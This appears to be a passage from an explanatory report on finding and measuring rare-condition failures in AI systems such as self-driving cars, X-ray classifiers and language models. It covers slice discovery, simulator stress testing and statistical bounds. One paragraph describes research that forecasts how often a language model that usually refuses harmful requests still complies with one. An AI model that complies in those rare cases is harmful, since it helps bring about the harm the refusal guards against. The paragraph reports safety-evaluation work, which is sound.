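| Doctorate | 400 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

The model does worse on people in professional occupations than on men, but the effect size is smaller for the professionals because the program compares each group with everyone else. It compares men with women, whose loss is only 0.22, and professionals with a mixed group whose loss is about 0.33. With the effect size threshold of 0.4 that Chung and colleagues used in some experiments, none of these groups would qualify, so the search would move on to combinations such as men with doctorates.

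The same search can compare two versions of a model and find the slices where the new one is worse. That could help a company catch a faulty update like the one behind Waymo's school bus recall, but only if the test cases included labeled examples of stopped school buses.

Slice Finder can't find a slice defined by something nobody recorded, such as the missing chest drains in the X-ray study. It also favours large slices, because Chung and colleagues wanted to find problems that noticeably affect overall performance. *AutoSlicer* (2022), a later program, discards slices below a minimum size. These programs may therefore skip a rare and dangerous condition, although favouring large slices makes sense for a developer trying to raise the average. Slice Finder also stops dividing a slice once it qualifies, so it could report "work zones" without showing that nearly all the crashes happened in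 a tenth of them.

When a search covers many subsets of test questions, some will show high error rates by chance. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, therefore checked suspicious patterns on test questions they had set aside. They first gave the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 a test with a known difficulty built in. The model got 65% of questions wrong when it had to follow a chain of three table lookups and 7.5% wrong when it needed only one, and their check confirmed this pattern.

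The paper then used samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks. An existing slice-search program found groups of questions with high error rates, but the paper's own check didn't confirm a gap in error rates for any of the properties chosen for testing, such as question length. The model's errors may still have followed a pattern, because in simulations with samples this small, the check confirmed a real gap of 15 percentage points less than a tenth of the time.

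### Grouping cases without labels

*Slice discovery* algorithms look for failing groups without relying on recorded features. One of the best known is Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, illustrate with a model that detects birds in photographs. Most of its training photos of birds also show sky, so it reports birds in empty skies. Nobody has labelled the photos "empty sky", but Domino can still find the group in three steps:

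1. **Embed.** A neural network turns each photo into a list of numbers called an embedding. The network has learned from pictures paired with text, so a photo of an empty sky gets numbers similar to those for the words "blue sky".
2. **Cluster.** An algorithm groups photos that have similar content, the same correct answer and the same output from the model. Empty skies that the model mistook for birds can then form a separate group from those it got right.
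3. **Describe.** The program averages the embeddings in a group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. It then picks the phrase whose embedding best matches what remains.

The clustering step looks for the groups that make the observed cases most likely. For a single case, the quantity is:

sum over groups of P(group) × P(embedding | group) × P(correct answer | group)^γ × P(model's output | group)^γ

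If γ is 0, the algorithm groups photos only by content. A higher γ gives more weight to the type of error, but the photos in a group may then have less in common.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they already knew a group of inputs on which the model did badly. The data included photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino identified the group in 36% of settings, while no earlier method did so in more than 23%. For photographs, its top description was the group's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the cause of the failure.

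Domino's clustering was weaker when the model relied on a shortcut. For those photographs, it did worse than a crude method that sorted cases by the correct answer and the model's output. This is a serious limitation because the chest drain was a shortcut of this kind. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give people "a false sense of security".

### Whether people draw the right conclusions

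An engineer also has to work out what the cases in a group have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well 15 computer science students could do this. The students looked at groups of 20 photos, many of which showed an object that a model had failed to detect, such as a train or a giraffe, and described the kind of photo they thought the model did badly on. The researchers then measured the model's accuracy on a new sample of photos that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than usual.

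Students were correct 73% of the time with groups from Domino, 49% with groups from another algorithm, PlaneSpot, and 35% with a random selection of the model's errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. The three students who saw the same group all agreed on what it showed in 25% of cases.

A description that fitted more of the photos was no more likely to be correct. When it fitted at least 15 of the 20, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the groups from the two algorithms. Suppose a model misses the train in 20 of 200 snowy photos, which is no worse than its usual rate. An algorithm that collects errors may show only those 20, and anyone looking at them will conclude that snow caused the errors.

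The researchers also left out 44 of the 180 descriptions because they found fewer than 15 matching photos for each. The results therefore provide the least evidence about rare conditions.

Finding the conditions in which a system fails involves looking at its successes too. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents a tool that tries to find every case matching a description, including those the model got right. *ProbeLLM* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. It groups a model's failures, pairs some of them with similar questions that the model answered correctly, and has a language model compare them to describe the weakness.

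A real pattern of errors may not be a fault in the model, or may hardly matter in use. Experts used a tool called *VISLIX* (2025) to examine 13 groups of errors by a car detector. The errors in one group, which showed cars partly hidden behind objects such as buses and fences, probably came from poor labels in the test data. Two other groups mostly showed cars on display with their bonnets open. The detector did fail on those, but this hardly matters for driving.

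There is evidence that searching without labels can find problems that are missed when results are split by recorded features. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) describes a test in which researchers added two artificial marks to images and treated only one as known. Splitting the results by the known mark missed the much larger performance gaps caused by the other. Slice discovery found those gaps without labels for either mark.

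*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), one of the most accurate recent methods, works only on models that first predict named concepts, such as a bird's size, and then base the answer on those predictions. This makes it possible to trace an error to the concept that caused it. To score a method, the researchers took the discovered group that best matched each known failing group and calculated how many of its ten most typical cases belonged to the known group. Across four sets of images, CB-SLICE scored from 78% to 100% and Domino from 41% to 86% on the same models.

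On a set of images that tests whether a model confuses land birds with water birds, CB-SLICE found a group of errors in which the model had misclassified land birds as medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. Researchers usually attribute errors on these images to the background, because most water birds in the training photos are on water, but the model got about 80% of land birds on water right. A developer who only added more photos of land birds on water might not have fixed the errors linked to size.

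However, people or another model must name and label the concepts, so the method can miss a failure that those concepts don't describe. High scores also don't show how many failing groups a method would miss in new data. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that researchers mostly measure precision, because the share of failing groups found depends on how they match discovered groups to real ones. In ordinary use, nobody has a full list of failing groups to compare against.

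### Searching a simulator for crashes

Slice methods can only analyse failures that already appear in the test data. *Adaptive stress testing* creates new ones in a simulator. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, have a learning algorithm control the random events in a simulation, such as wind, sensor errors or the behaviour of other vehicles. It looks for the likeliest sequence of events that ends in a failure:

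maximise p(event 1) × p(event 2) × … × p(event T), provided that the sequence ends in a failure

Likelihood matters in a search for failures because almost any car will crash if another swerves into it at the last moment. Suppose one crash requires a single sensor error with a probability of 1 in 1,000,000, and another requires three smaller errors in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 50. The second crash has a probability of 1 in 125,000. It is eight times as likely as the first, so engineers can learn more from it about what might happen on the road.

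The algorithm learns through rewards. At each step it receives the logarithm of the event's probability, which is lower for less likely events. (Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities.) It gets a bonus if the run ends in a failure. Otherwise it gets a penalty that grows with the distance by which the vehicles missed each other, so it learns to produce closer and closer misses.

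Lee and colleagues applied this to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. ACAS X was safer on average than the system it was to replace, with 17% to 54% fewer near collisions in large sets of simulated encounters. To find when near collisions could still happen, the researchers searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found a near collision in 18 of them.

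In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond to the first instruction, so a pilot told to climb started climbing from below the other aircraft. The researchers started with encounters that were likely to be dangerous, and the algorithm then tried to make them worse, so the 18% is not a failure rate.

A second version of the method runs two systems and rewards failures that occur in only one. Lee and colleagues used it to look for encounters in which ACAS X failed and the older system didn't. Researchers could use a simulated human driver as the second system to look for crashes that a person would have avoided, the kind of failure that an average hides. The results would depend heavily on how realistic the simulated driver was.

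*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), Corso, Du and colleagues observed that the method tends to find crashes no driver could avoid and to repeat the same type of crash. They got more varied failures by building knowledge about driving into the search.

Both problems were still present when *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck. In simulation, a car cut in front of the truck while random errors distorted the truck's estimate of the car's position. Ordinary random testing produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. After training, adaptive stress testing produced collisions in about 95% of 300 runs, but the collisions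 were much alike and required much less likely errors than the collisions a second method found.

That second method trains a program to generate sequences of errors, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, and retrains the program on those. It produced only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more likely and more varied. In four of the nine, the truck physically could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the driving software.

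Warner and colleagues assumed the largest errors that a safety requirement might allow, instead of using errors measured on a real sensor. The assumed errors had a standard deviation of 2 metres in the distance to a car 50 metres ahead. The collisions therefore show what could happen with a sensor that barely met the requirement, and a better sensor should do at least as well.

A simulator search is limited to the events its designers include and the outcomes they count as failures. This search varied only the apparent position of one car, so it could not have found a problem with reflective clothing. A search that counts only collisions would have missed most of the failures behind Waymo's recalls.

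### What use reveals

Ordinary use can reveal conditions that were not in anyone's list, test data or simulator. For example, public complaints prompted the gravel tests by Macnabb and colleagues. ISO 21448 requires companies to keep monitoring their systems in the field, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains.

People are more likely to complain about failures they can see. A driver will notice when a car takes longer to stop on gravel, but a patient whose collapsed lung goes undetected may never learn that software had examined the X-ray. Waiting for reports also means that someone has to encounter the failure first, and with air bags many of those people were children.

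Near misses can give an earlier warning. Warner and colleagues calculated how soon two vehicles would collide if they kept moving as they were, and counted anything under 1.5 seconds as a near miss. The 300 runs with nine collisions also had ten near misses. A company could calculate the same measure from its cars' sensor records without waiting for a complaint. But if a car misjudges where another vehicle is, its records may not show how close the two came.

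A reported failure can also improve later tests. Parashar and Fan (2026) build test scenarios from records of real failures in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*. Engineers could then vary the light, speed or road layout to find out which other conditions cause the same failure.

### When a search finds nothing

None of these methods can show that every failing condition has been found. Lee and colleagues' search found no near collision in 82 of the 100 aircraft encounters. They point out that a near collision may have been impossible in those encounters, or the algorithm may have failed to find one. The same uncertainty applies when a system passes every scenario on a list, or when a slice search finds no bad slices.

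Formal verification can sometimes prove that a failure is impossible, but only in a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings. Engineers often have to simplify that model to make the proof feasible, and a real road can contain something the model leaves out. ISO 21448 instead requires evidence that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptably low, so engineers have to estimate how often a system will fail in ways nobody has yet seen.

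## How to measure failure rates in rare conditions

Even when a system has never failed in some condition, engineers can use simple statistics to set an upper limit on its failure rate there. But showing that a rare condition causes few deaths would take more miles than any fleet could drive, so they use shortcuts that each add an assumption.

### The rule of three

If failures happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the number of failures in n miles follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of having none is:

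P(no failures in n miles) = e^(−λn)

The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record is. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n = 2.996 / n, or about 3 / n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and it applies to cases as well as miles. If the hip-fracture model had caught all 38 subtle fractures instead of missing about four, its true miss rate could still have been as high as 3/38, or about 8%.

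Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to do this. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles at the time. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since driven 271 million miles without a driver.

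The required distance of 275 million miles assumes no deaths. One death would raise the 3 in the formula to 4.74 and the required distance to 435 million miles. Even a fleet with half the human death rate would have a 78% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles, so it would usually fail a test that allows none.

Other kinds of proof take longer. The first two columns below come from Kalra and Paddock. The last column applies their figures for deaths to a condition that makes up 1% of driving and is as dangerous for human drivers as the average road.

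| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed, deaths | Miles needed, reported injuries | Miles needed, deaths in a 1% condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than people's, if there are no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 27.5 billion |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 880 billion |
| Rate 20% lower than people's (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 1.1 trillion |

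The hundredfold increase arises because the fleet still needs 275 million clean miles in the condition but meets it in only one mile of every hundred. If 275 million clean miles were instead spread evenly over 100 conditions, each condition would have only 2.75 million. The upper bound on the death rate in each would be 109 deaths per 100 million miles, a hundred times the human average.

The distance is shorter if the condition is also more dangerous for people. If they die five times as often per mile in that condition, 5.5 billion miles of ordinary driving are enough, provided that somebody has measured the human death rate there.

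It takes much less driving to detect a high crash rate in a particular condition than to confirm a low one. At the machine's invented work-zone rate of 60 crashes per million miles, a fleet would have a 95% chance of at least one crash in 50,000 work-zone miles, which it would cover in 5 million miles of ordinary driving.

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on a failure rate at about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure. Identical cars can break the assumption of independence. If a thousand cars pass a lane closure each day and their shared software misreads it on one day in a hundred, they have a 74% chance of getting through a 30-day month without a mistake. Applying the rule to those 30,000 clean passes would put the failure rate below 1 in 10,000, when it is really 1 in 100. Because the cars all succeed or fail together each day, the month provides only 30 independent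 trials, and the correct bound is 3/30, or 10%.

### Testing the condition on purpose

The most direct way to avoid the hundredfold increase is to create the condition deliberately. The researchers who tested ABS on gravel did this, and a few stops per vehicle were enough because the effect was so consistent. Deliberate testing helps much less with measuring death rates, because 275 million miles is too far to drive even if every mile is in a work zone.

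This method assumes that the tests resemble the condition as it occurs in real use. A track with neatly spaced cones may be easier than a real work zone, and a tester who picks only the worst sites will overestimate the failure rate. If the tester can list the sites or cases, testing a random sample of them avoids both problems.

Companies often don't have a random sample of how their AI models perform in use, because staff tend to review the conversations that somebody complained about. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested the effect of this bias on conversations in which users had rated every response. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear, then treated the samples as random. Larger samples didn't remove the bias, and the 95% confidence intervals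 contained the true average far less than 95% of the time.

### Importance sampling

In a simulator, a tester can make dangerous events common and then correct for having done so. This is *importance sampling*. Let p be the probability of a test's events in ordinary traffic and q their probability in the altered simulation. Then:

estimated crash rate = (1/n) × sum over n tests of (1 if the test ends in a crash, otherwise 0) × p / q

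In an invented example, the car ahead brakes hard in 1 of every 10,000 encounters. The machine crashes in 2% of those encounters and in no others, so its true crash rate is 2 per million. Ordinary simulation would take 10 million encounters to produce about 20 crashes. If the tester makes the car ahead brake hard in half of all runs, 2,000 runs will produce as many. Each crash gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002:

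estimated crash rate = 20 × 0.0002 / 2,000 = 0.000002, or 2 per million

The estimate is correct on average only if every event that could cause a crash has some chance of appearing in the altered simulation. If the simulator contains no cyclists, for example, the estimate will leave out crashes with cyclists, however the results are weighted.

Even when importance sampling is correct on average, a single set of runs can mislead. Suppose the machine also crashes in one in a million encounters without hard braking, which raises its true rate to 3 per million. The 1,000 runs without hard braking have only a 0.1% chance of containing such a crash. The tester will almost always estimate about 2 per million, and very occasionally about 1,000 per million. Importance sampling therefore works best when the tester already knows roughly what causes the crashes, and it can produce an underestimate that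 looks precise when there is a cause nobody suspected.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) simulated traffic in which the surrounding cars mostly drove as people do, but a learning algorithm chose which cars would make a dangerous move and when. Most moments in traffic carry no risk of a crash, so the researchers trained the algorithm only on the few that do, which removed 99.3% of the data in one experiment.

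On a simulated two-lane highway, ordinary testing needed 190 million runs of 400 metres to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, while the new method needed 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. With the new method, the car crashed roughly 20,000 times as often as in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the estimates for each type of crash matched those from ordinary testing.

Feng and colleagues then drove a real automated car among virtual cars on two test tracks. They reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other. They calculated that ordinary testing would have taken more than 20 million runs on each.

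These speed-ups are relative to other simulated traffic. The researchers built that traffic from recordings of human driving, but they didn't compare the estimated crash rates with the car's record on public roads. The tests also varied only the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles, so they didn't measure how the car performs in rain or fog.

### From near misses to crashes

Near misses are far more common than crashes, so a tester can count them even in a condition in which the vehicles have driven little. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) studied hard braking recorded through Google's Android Auto on roads in California and Virginia. Hard braking occurred on 18 times as many road segments as crashes did. Segments with more hard braking also had higher crash rates, after the researchers accounted for road type, number of lanes and other features.

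But the link between hard stops and crashes was much stronger in Virginia (coefficient 0.23) than in California (0.02). No single formula for estimating crashes from hard stops would work in both states, and one derived from data on dry roads may not work in snow.

The near misses also have to share a cause with the crashes, and the two have to rise and fall in frequency together. The paper takes both tests from earlier research. Hard braking means the driver noticed the danger. A car that fails to recognise a work zone doesn't brake for it, so it could repeatedly enter closed lanes and still record little hard braking. For that failure, it makes more sense to count entries into closed lanes.

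A count of near misses doesn't by itself give the probability of a crash, as *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out. *Extreme value theory* tries to bridge the gap by extending the pattern of near misses to the point of collision. Researchers often use time to collision, the measure that defined near misses in the truck simulation. They take the near misses below some threshold, fit a curve to how quickly these thin out as the time gets shorter, and read off the probability of reaching zero:

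P(near miss becomes a crash) = (1 + ξ × threshold / σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ describes how spread out the near misses are, and ξ describes the shape of the tail. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds and a σ of 0.4, a ξ of −0.20 gives a probability of 0.25 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 1,000. A ξ of −0.25 gives 0.0625 to the fourth power, or about 1 in 66,000. This small change in ξ reduces the probability by a factor of 64, and a few dozen near misses from a rare condition aren't enough to estimate ξ that precisely.

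The method also assumes that crashes differ from near misses only in severity. This is plausible for cars that follow too closely, but less so for a software fault that has no mild form, such as one that lets the car keep driving into deep water.

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, used the method to predict yearly crashes from simulated near misses at five intersections with traffic lights in Leeds, UK. They simulated five one-hour runs at each intersection with a traffic model trained on recordings of real driving. When they fitted each hour separately and averaged the results, all five predictions fell within the 95% confidence intervals for the real crash rates. For example, the prediction for an intersection with 2.67 crashes a year was 4.25.

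This is encouraging, but the intervals were wide. Three crashes in three years are consistent with a rate of 0.2 to 2.9 crashes a year. When the researchers instead combined the five hours before fitting, only three of the five predictions fell within the intervals, and several were close to zero.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) adapts extreme value theory to language models. A model that refuses a harmful request almost every time may still comply once in 100,000 attempts, which matters when it answers millions of requests. The researchers estimated the probability of compliance for each of 100 to 1,000 test prompts, then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

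The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and they were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts was too low 72% of the time. Both methods rely on users sending the same mix of prompts as the test contains, so neither can forecast failures on kinds of questions missing from the test.

### Borrowing from other conditions

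A *hierarchical model* makes up for scarce data in one condition by using results from the others. It pulls each condition's estimate towards the overall rate, and pulls harder when the condition has few cases. In the standard version that Kawano and colleagues build on, the simplest form is:

estimate = w × rate in the condition + (1 − w) × overall rate

w = variance between conditions / (variance between conditions + sampling variance)

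For example, a system might fail on 5% of cases overall, with true failure rates that vary across conditions by a standard deviation of 2 percentage points (a variance of 0.0004). In one rare condition, it fails on 4 of 20 cases, or 20%. The sampling variance is 0.2 × 0.8 / 20 = 0.008, so w, the weight given to the condition's own rate, is 0.0004 / 0.0084, or about 0.05. The estimated failure rate for the condition is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 5%, or about 5.7%. With 400 failures in 2,000 cases, w would be 0.83 and the estimate 17.5%.

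Pulling a condition's estimated failure rate strongly toward the average is often right. A condition with a true rate of 5% will produce at least 4 failures in 20 cases about 1.6% of the time, so among 100 such conditions, one or two will probably look this bad by chance. But if the true rate is 20%, the model's estimate will be too low, and readers may miss a condition that is four times as dangerous as average.

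*Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) gives an exact rule for when pooling reduces the expected squared error. If the estimate is pulled all the way to the overall rate, pooling helps when the squared distance between the condition's true rate and the overall rate is smaller than the sampling variance. Suppose the overall rate is 5% and the condition has 20 cases. If its true rate is 10%, the squared distance is 25 square percentage points and the sampling variance is 45, so pooling helps. If its true rate is 20%, the squared distance is 225 and the sampling variance is 80, so pooling hurts. Pooling therefore does the most damage to conditions that are both rare and very different from the rest, which are the ones safety engineers most want to find.

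Something like this may have happened with Medicare's Hospital Compare, which publishes death rates for American hospitals. According to *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (2015), Medicare's method removed nearly all the differences in mortality among hospitals that treated few patients. Other research had generally found higher death rates at these hospitals, even after adjusting for how sick their patients were.

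A better model pulls each condition's estimated failure rate towards the rate expected from its characteristics. Kawano and colleagues tested this on a language model, using about a tenth of 9,324 benchmark questions to estimate its accuracy on 34 types of task. Without pooling, the typical error was 8.2 percentage points, and pulling every task type towards one overall average barely reduced it. Accounting for how difficult the questions were for earlier models, and grouping related task types, reduced the error to 5.9 points. However, this method could hide a weakness that is new to the latest model, because the estimate relies on results from models that didn't have it.

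### False alarms when testing many conditions

Testing many conditions separately creates the opposite problem. Suppose a system is no worse than people in any of 20 independent conditions, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm:

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

Real conditions such as night and unlit roads overlap, which changes the exact figure. A search for conditions in which the automation fails can also involve far more than 20 comparisons.

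Small groups are especially likely to have extreme rates by chance. Tu and Gilthorpe (2007), in *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?*, reanalysed death rates for 152 English hospital trusts after a newspaper had named the hospitals with the highest and lowest rates. The pattern was consistent with chance variation, which is larger in small trusts, so a small hospital can easily rank first or last without being unusually good or bad.

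The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 conditions, each is tested at the 0.25% level, and the chance of any false alarm falls to about 5%. However, the correction also misses more real problems. In a condition where human drivers would have had 10 crashes, the machine must have at least 16 to trigger an alarm at the 5% level and 21 at the 0.25% level. If the machine's true crash rate is double the human rate, the stricter threshold lowers the chance of an alarm from 84% to 44%.

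Collecting new data on the suspicious conditions works better. If engineers test all 20 conditions at the 5% level, then retest only those that raised an alarm, the chance that any false alarm survives both rounds is again about 5%. But the chance of detecting the doubled crash rate is now 0.84 × 0.84, or 71%. The retest requires more data only for those few conditions. These data have to be separate from the cases that raised the alarm, because reusing those cases would repeat the same chance result.

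### Whether simulated crashes match real ones

Importance sampling and many near-miss studies depend on a simulator, and a simulator can reproduce everyday traffic realistically but not crashes. In the Leeds study, the learned traffic model reproduced speeds and times to collision at intersections more accurately than a standard rule-based simulator. Liu and colleagues also counted the crashes it produced and scaled them up to a year. Three intersections had no simulated crashes, and the other two had 1,752 and 47,304 a year, compared with 0.67 and 2.67 in reality.

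Part of this result comes from the short simulation. Each intersection was simulated for only five hours, so a single crash scales up to 1,752 a year, and even a perfect simulator would be expected to produce none. But 47,304 a year means 27 crashes in five hours, which is too many to be chance. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to training data that contained hardly any crashes, so the model had learned how drivers recover from dangerous situations but not how they crash. It also produced almost no speeds above 10 metres per second (22 mph), which would seriously limit its use for studying freeways.

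Simulating a driverless car adds another source of error, because the simulator has to reproduce what the car's sensors detect as well as how traffic moves. The cars that failed to brake for pedestrians wearing reflective strips would have passed a simulated test that gave the software the pedestrian's exact position.

One way to correct a simulator is to repeat a random sample of its scenarios in reality. Kawano and colleagues describe a formula for combining cheap predictions with a few real results, and it could serve here too:

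estimate = average simulated result over all scenarios + average of (real result − simulated result) over the sample

This removes the simulator's average error, but poor predictions can increase the typical error, which rose from 8.2 to about 10.5 percentage points in their benchmark study. A version that gave less weight to weak predictions avoided most of that increase. The correction also needs real results that vary, so it can work for stopping distances or entries into closed lanes. A small real sample will contain no crashes, so it can't show whether the simulated crash rate is too low.

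### What a software update does to past evidence

All these estimates describe the system that produced the data. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, says the inference from accident-free driving assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". A software update or a move to a new city violates that assumption.

Taken strictly, this method restarts the mileage count with each new version. If a version drove 17 million miles without a death, about as far as the Waymo release with the school bus fault, the upper bound on its death rate would be 18 per 100 million miles, 16 times the human average. In a condition that makes up 1% of driving, the bound would be 1,600 times the human average. With an update every few months, no version would drive far enough to prove its safety this way.

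Most updates change only part of the software, so discarding every mile driven before an update is too strict. Counting all those miles in full is too generous, because an update can create a fault in a condition that the old version handled well. Waymo's August 2025 release created such a fault around school buses, and the millions of miles its cars had driven before then did not reveal it. An engineer could count each old mile as, say, half a mile, but no calculation supplies the right fraction. The fraction would also have to differ between conditions, and nobody can be sure in advance which ones an update has affected.

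Running both versions through the same recorded or simulated scenarios gives more useful evidence. If they behave identically in 10,000 randomly chosen work-zone scenarios, the rule of three puts the share of such scenarios in which they differ below about 3 in 10,000. The old version's record therefore still applies to nearly all of them. But if serious failures are much rarer than 3 in 10,000, different behavior in the remaining few scenarios could still multiply the number of failures.

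## Keeping a system out of the conditions it handles badly

A developer who finds that a system handles a condition badly, or can't measure how badly, can keep the system out of that condition and still use it everywhere else. This helps only if the system stays out of the condition in practice and whoever takes over handles it better.

### How to write the limits

An automated system's *operational design domain* is the stated set of conditions in which it should work. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), manufacturers of driverless vehicles set these conditions. As issued in 2022, the regulation also lists conditions that a vehicle must be able to recognise, including rain, snow, fog, light, time of day, lane markings and the type of road. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft of a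 UN regulation also requires manufacturers to describe the traffic and other road users a vehicle can expect.

A domain might consist of streets in three named districts with speed limits up to 45 mph, at any time of day, provided there is no snow and at most 5 millimetres of rain an hour. "Light rain" would be too vague, because the software needs a number to compare with a measurement.

A car can be inside its written domain and still meet something its software has never learned to handle. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on landing aircraft by camera, notes that limits written for a whole system don't always match the limits of the data behind its machine-learning parts. A pedestrian in reflective strips on a clear night would fit almost any written domain, yet two of the three cars in Kidd and Spivey's tests didn't brake for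 one. Developers often use machine learning because they can't specify every situation in advance, and for the same reason they can't fully specify the system's limits.

### Limits on a map and limits a car has to sense

A freeway stays in the same place, so a company can remove it from the map its cars use to plan routes. The cars then stay off it without having to recognise any danger. But a flooded road may have been dry an hour earlier, so a car usually has to detect the water itself.

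The detector may fail in the same conditions as the driving software. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) gives the example of a car whose domain excludes heavy snow. If the car doesn't detect that the snow is heavy, it keeps driving in weather it can't handle.

Suppose a car mishandles 10% of work zones, and a detector that should keep it out misses 5% of them. If the two failures are unrelated, the car mishandles 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of work zones. If the same odd layout of cones causes both, the figure could be as high as 5%. The failures are more likely to overlap if the car and the detector share cameras or learned from similar training data. A detector that uses other information, such as a road agency's list of closures, should fail at different times, although the list won't include a lane that closed five minutes ago.

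A company can also exclude a broader condition that is easier to recognise than the one its system handles badly. California's order keeps Waymo off whole freeways because the cars can't reliably avoid the work zones on them. Waymo has done something similar with floods. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported on 18 November that several cars had caused traffic jams during a storm because they couldn't get through flooded streets. Five days later, Waymo stopped service across the Bay Area before the next storm arrived, citing the forecast and unusually high tides, according to *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (ABC News, 2026). Relying on a forecast stops service across a whole region when perhaps a few dozen streets will flood, but it doesn't require a car to judge how deep the water is.

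But a broad limit also excludes driving the system does well. In the invented work-zone example, the system has 50 more crashes than people per million work-zone miles and 3 fewer per million dry miles. If people drive the excluded miles instead, a limit that covers more than about 17 dry miles for each work-zone mile (50 / 3) causes more crashes than it prevents. The storm pause probably excluded little driving of this kind, because city officials had already asked people to avoid nonessential travel.

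### Stopping at the limit

When a driverless vehicle reaches the edge of its domain, the EU regulation requires a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, in which the vehicle signals, slows and stops in the safest possible place. It may move again only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the manoeuvre is gone.

The vehicle should normally slow by no more than 4 metres per second squared, which determines how early it has to detect the limit:

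stopping distance = v² / (2 × 4)

A car braking at 4 m/s² takes about 4.5 seconds and 40 metres to stop from 40 mph, the speed limit on the road in Waymo's flood recall. From 65 mph it needs 106 metres. A car that recognises a flood only 20 metres ahead has to brake harder or drive into it. The regulation therefore also requires vehicles to anticipate leaving their operating domain.

Stopping is not always safe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) avoids calling the result a "safe condition", because a stopped car can still pose an unacceptable risk. A car stopped in a live freeway lane is one example. Even on a slow street, a row of stopped robotaxis may block an ambulance.

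Remote staff can help a stopped car move, but the EU regulation doesn't let them drive it. They can approve a manoeuvre that the software proposes, or have the car creep to a better spot at up to 6 km/h. Remote help works well when the software needs a person's judgment, for example on whether a cone really closes the lane. It is less useful when the software can't carry out the manoeuvre safely.

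Remote help may also run short when the cars most need it. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs three minutes of help every 100 hours. That makes ten requests an hour, or half an hour of work, which one or two people can handle. If a storm stops 200 cars at once, helping them all takes ten hours of work, and a team of five would need two hours to clear the queue. An overloaded mobile network would make the wait longer. Koopman and Widen describe a stranding of robotaxis that people blamed on such an overload.

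### Declining individual cases

An X-ray model can't stay off certain roads, but it can decline to answer when its confidence is low. Researchers call this *abstention*. A developer sets a confidence threshold, and cases below it go to a person. The error rate then depends on the threshold:

error among answered cases = wrong answers / cases answered

This error can be plotted against the share of cases the model answers. If confidence is a good guide to correctness, the error falls as the model answers fewer cases, but if the two are unrelated, the curve is flat.

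A curve for all cases together can hide a group for which the error rises. In this invented example, a model answers every case or only the half in which it is most confident:

| | All | Common group | Rare group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Wrong if the model answers every case | 85 (8.5%) | 45 (5%) | 40 (40%) |
| Cases answered above the threshold | 500 | 460 | 40 |
| Wrong among those answered | 25 (5%) | 5 (1.1%) | 20 (50%) |

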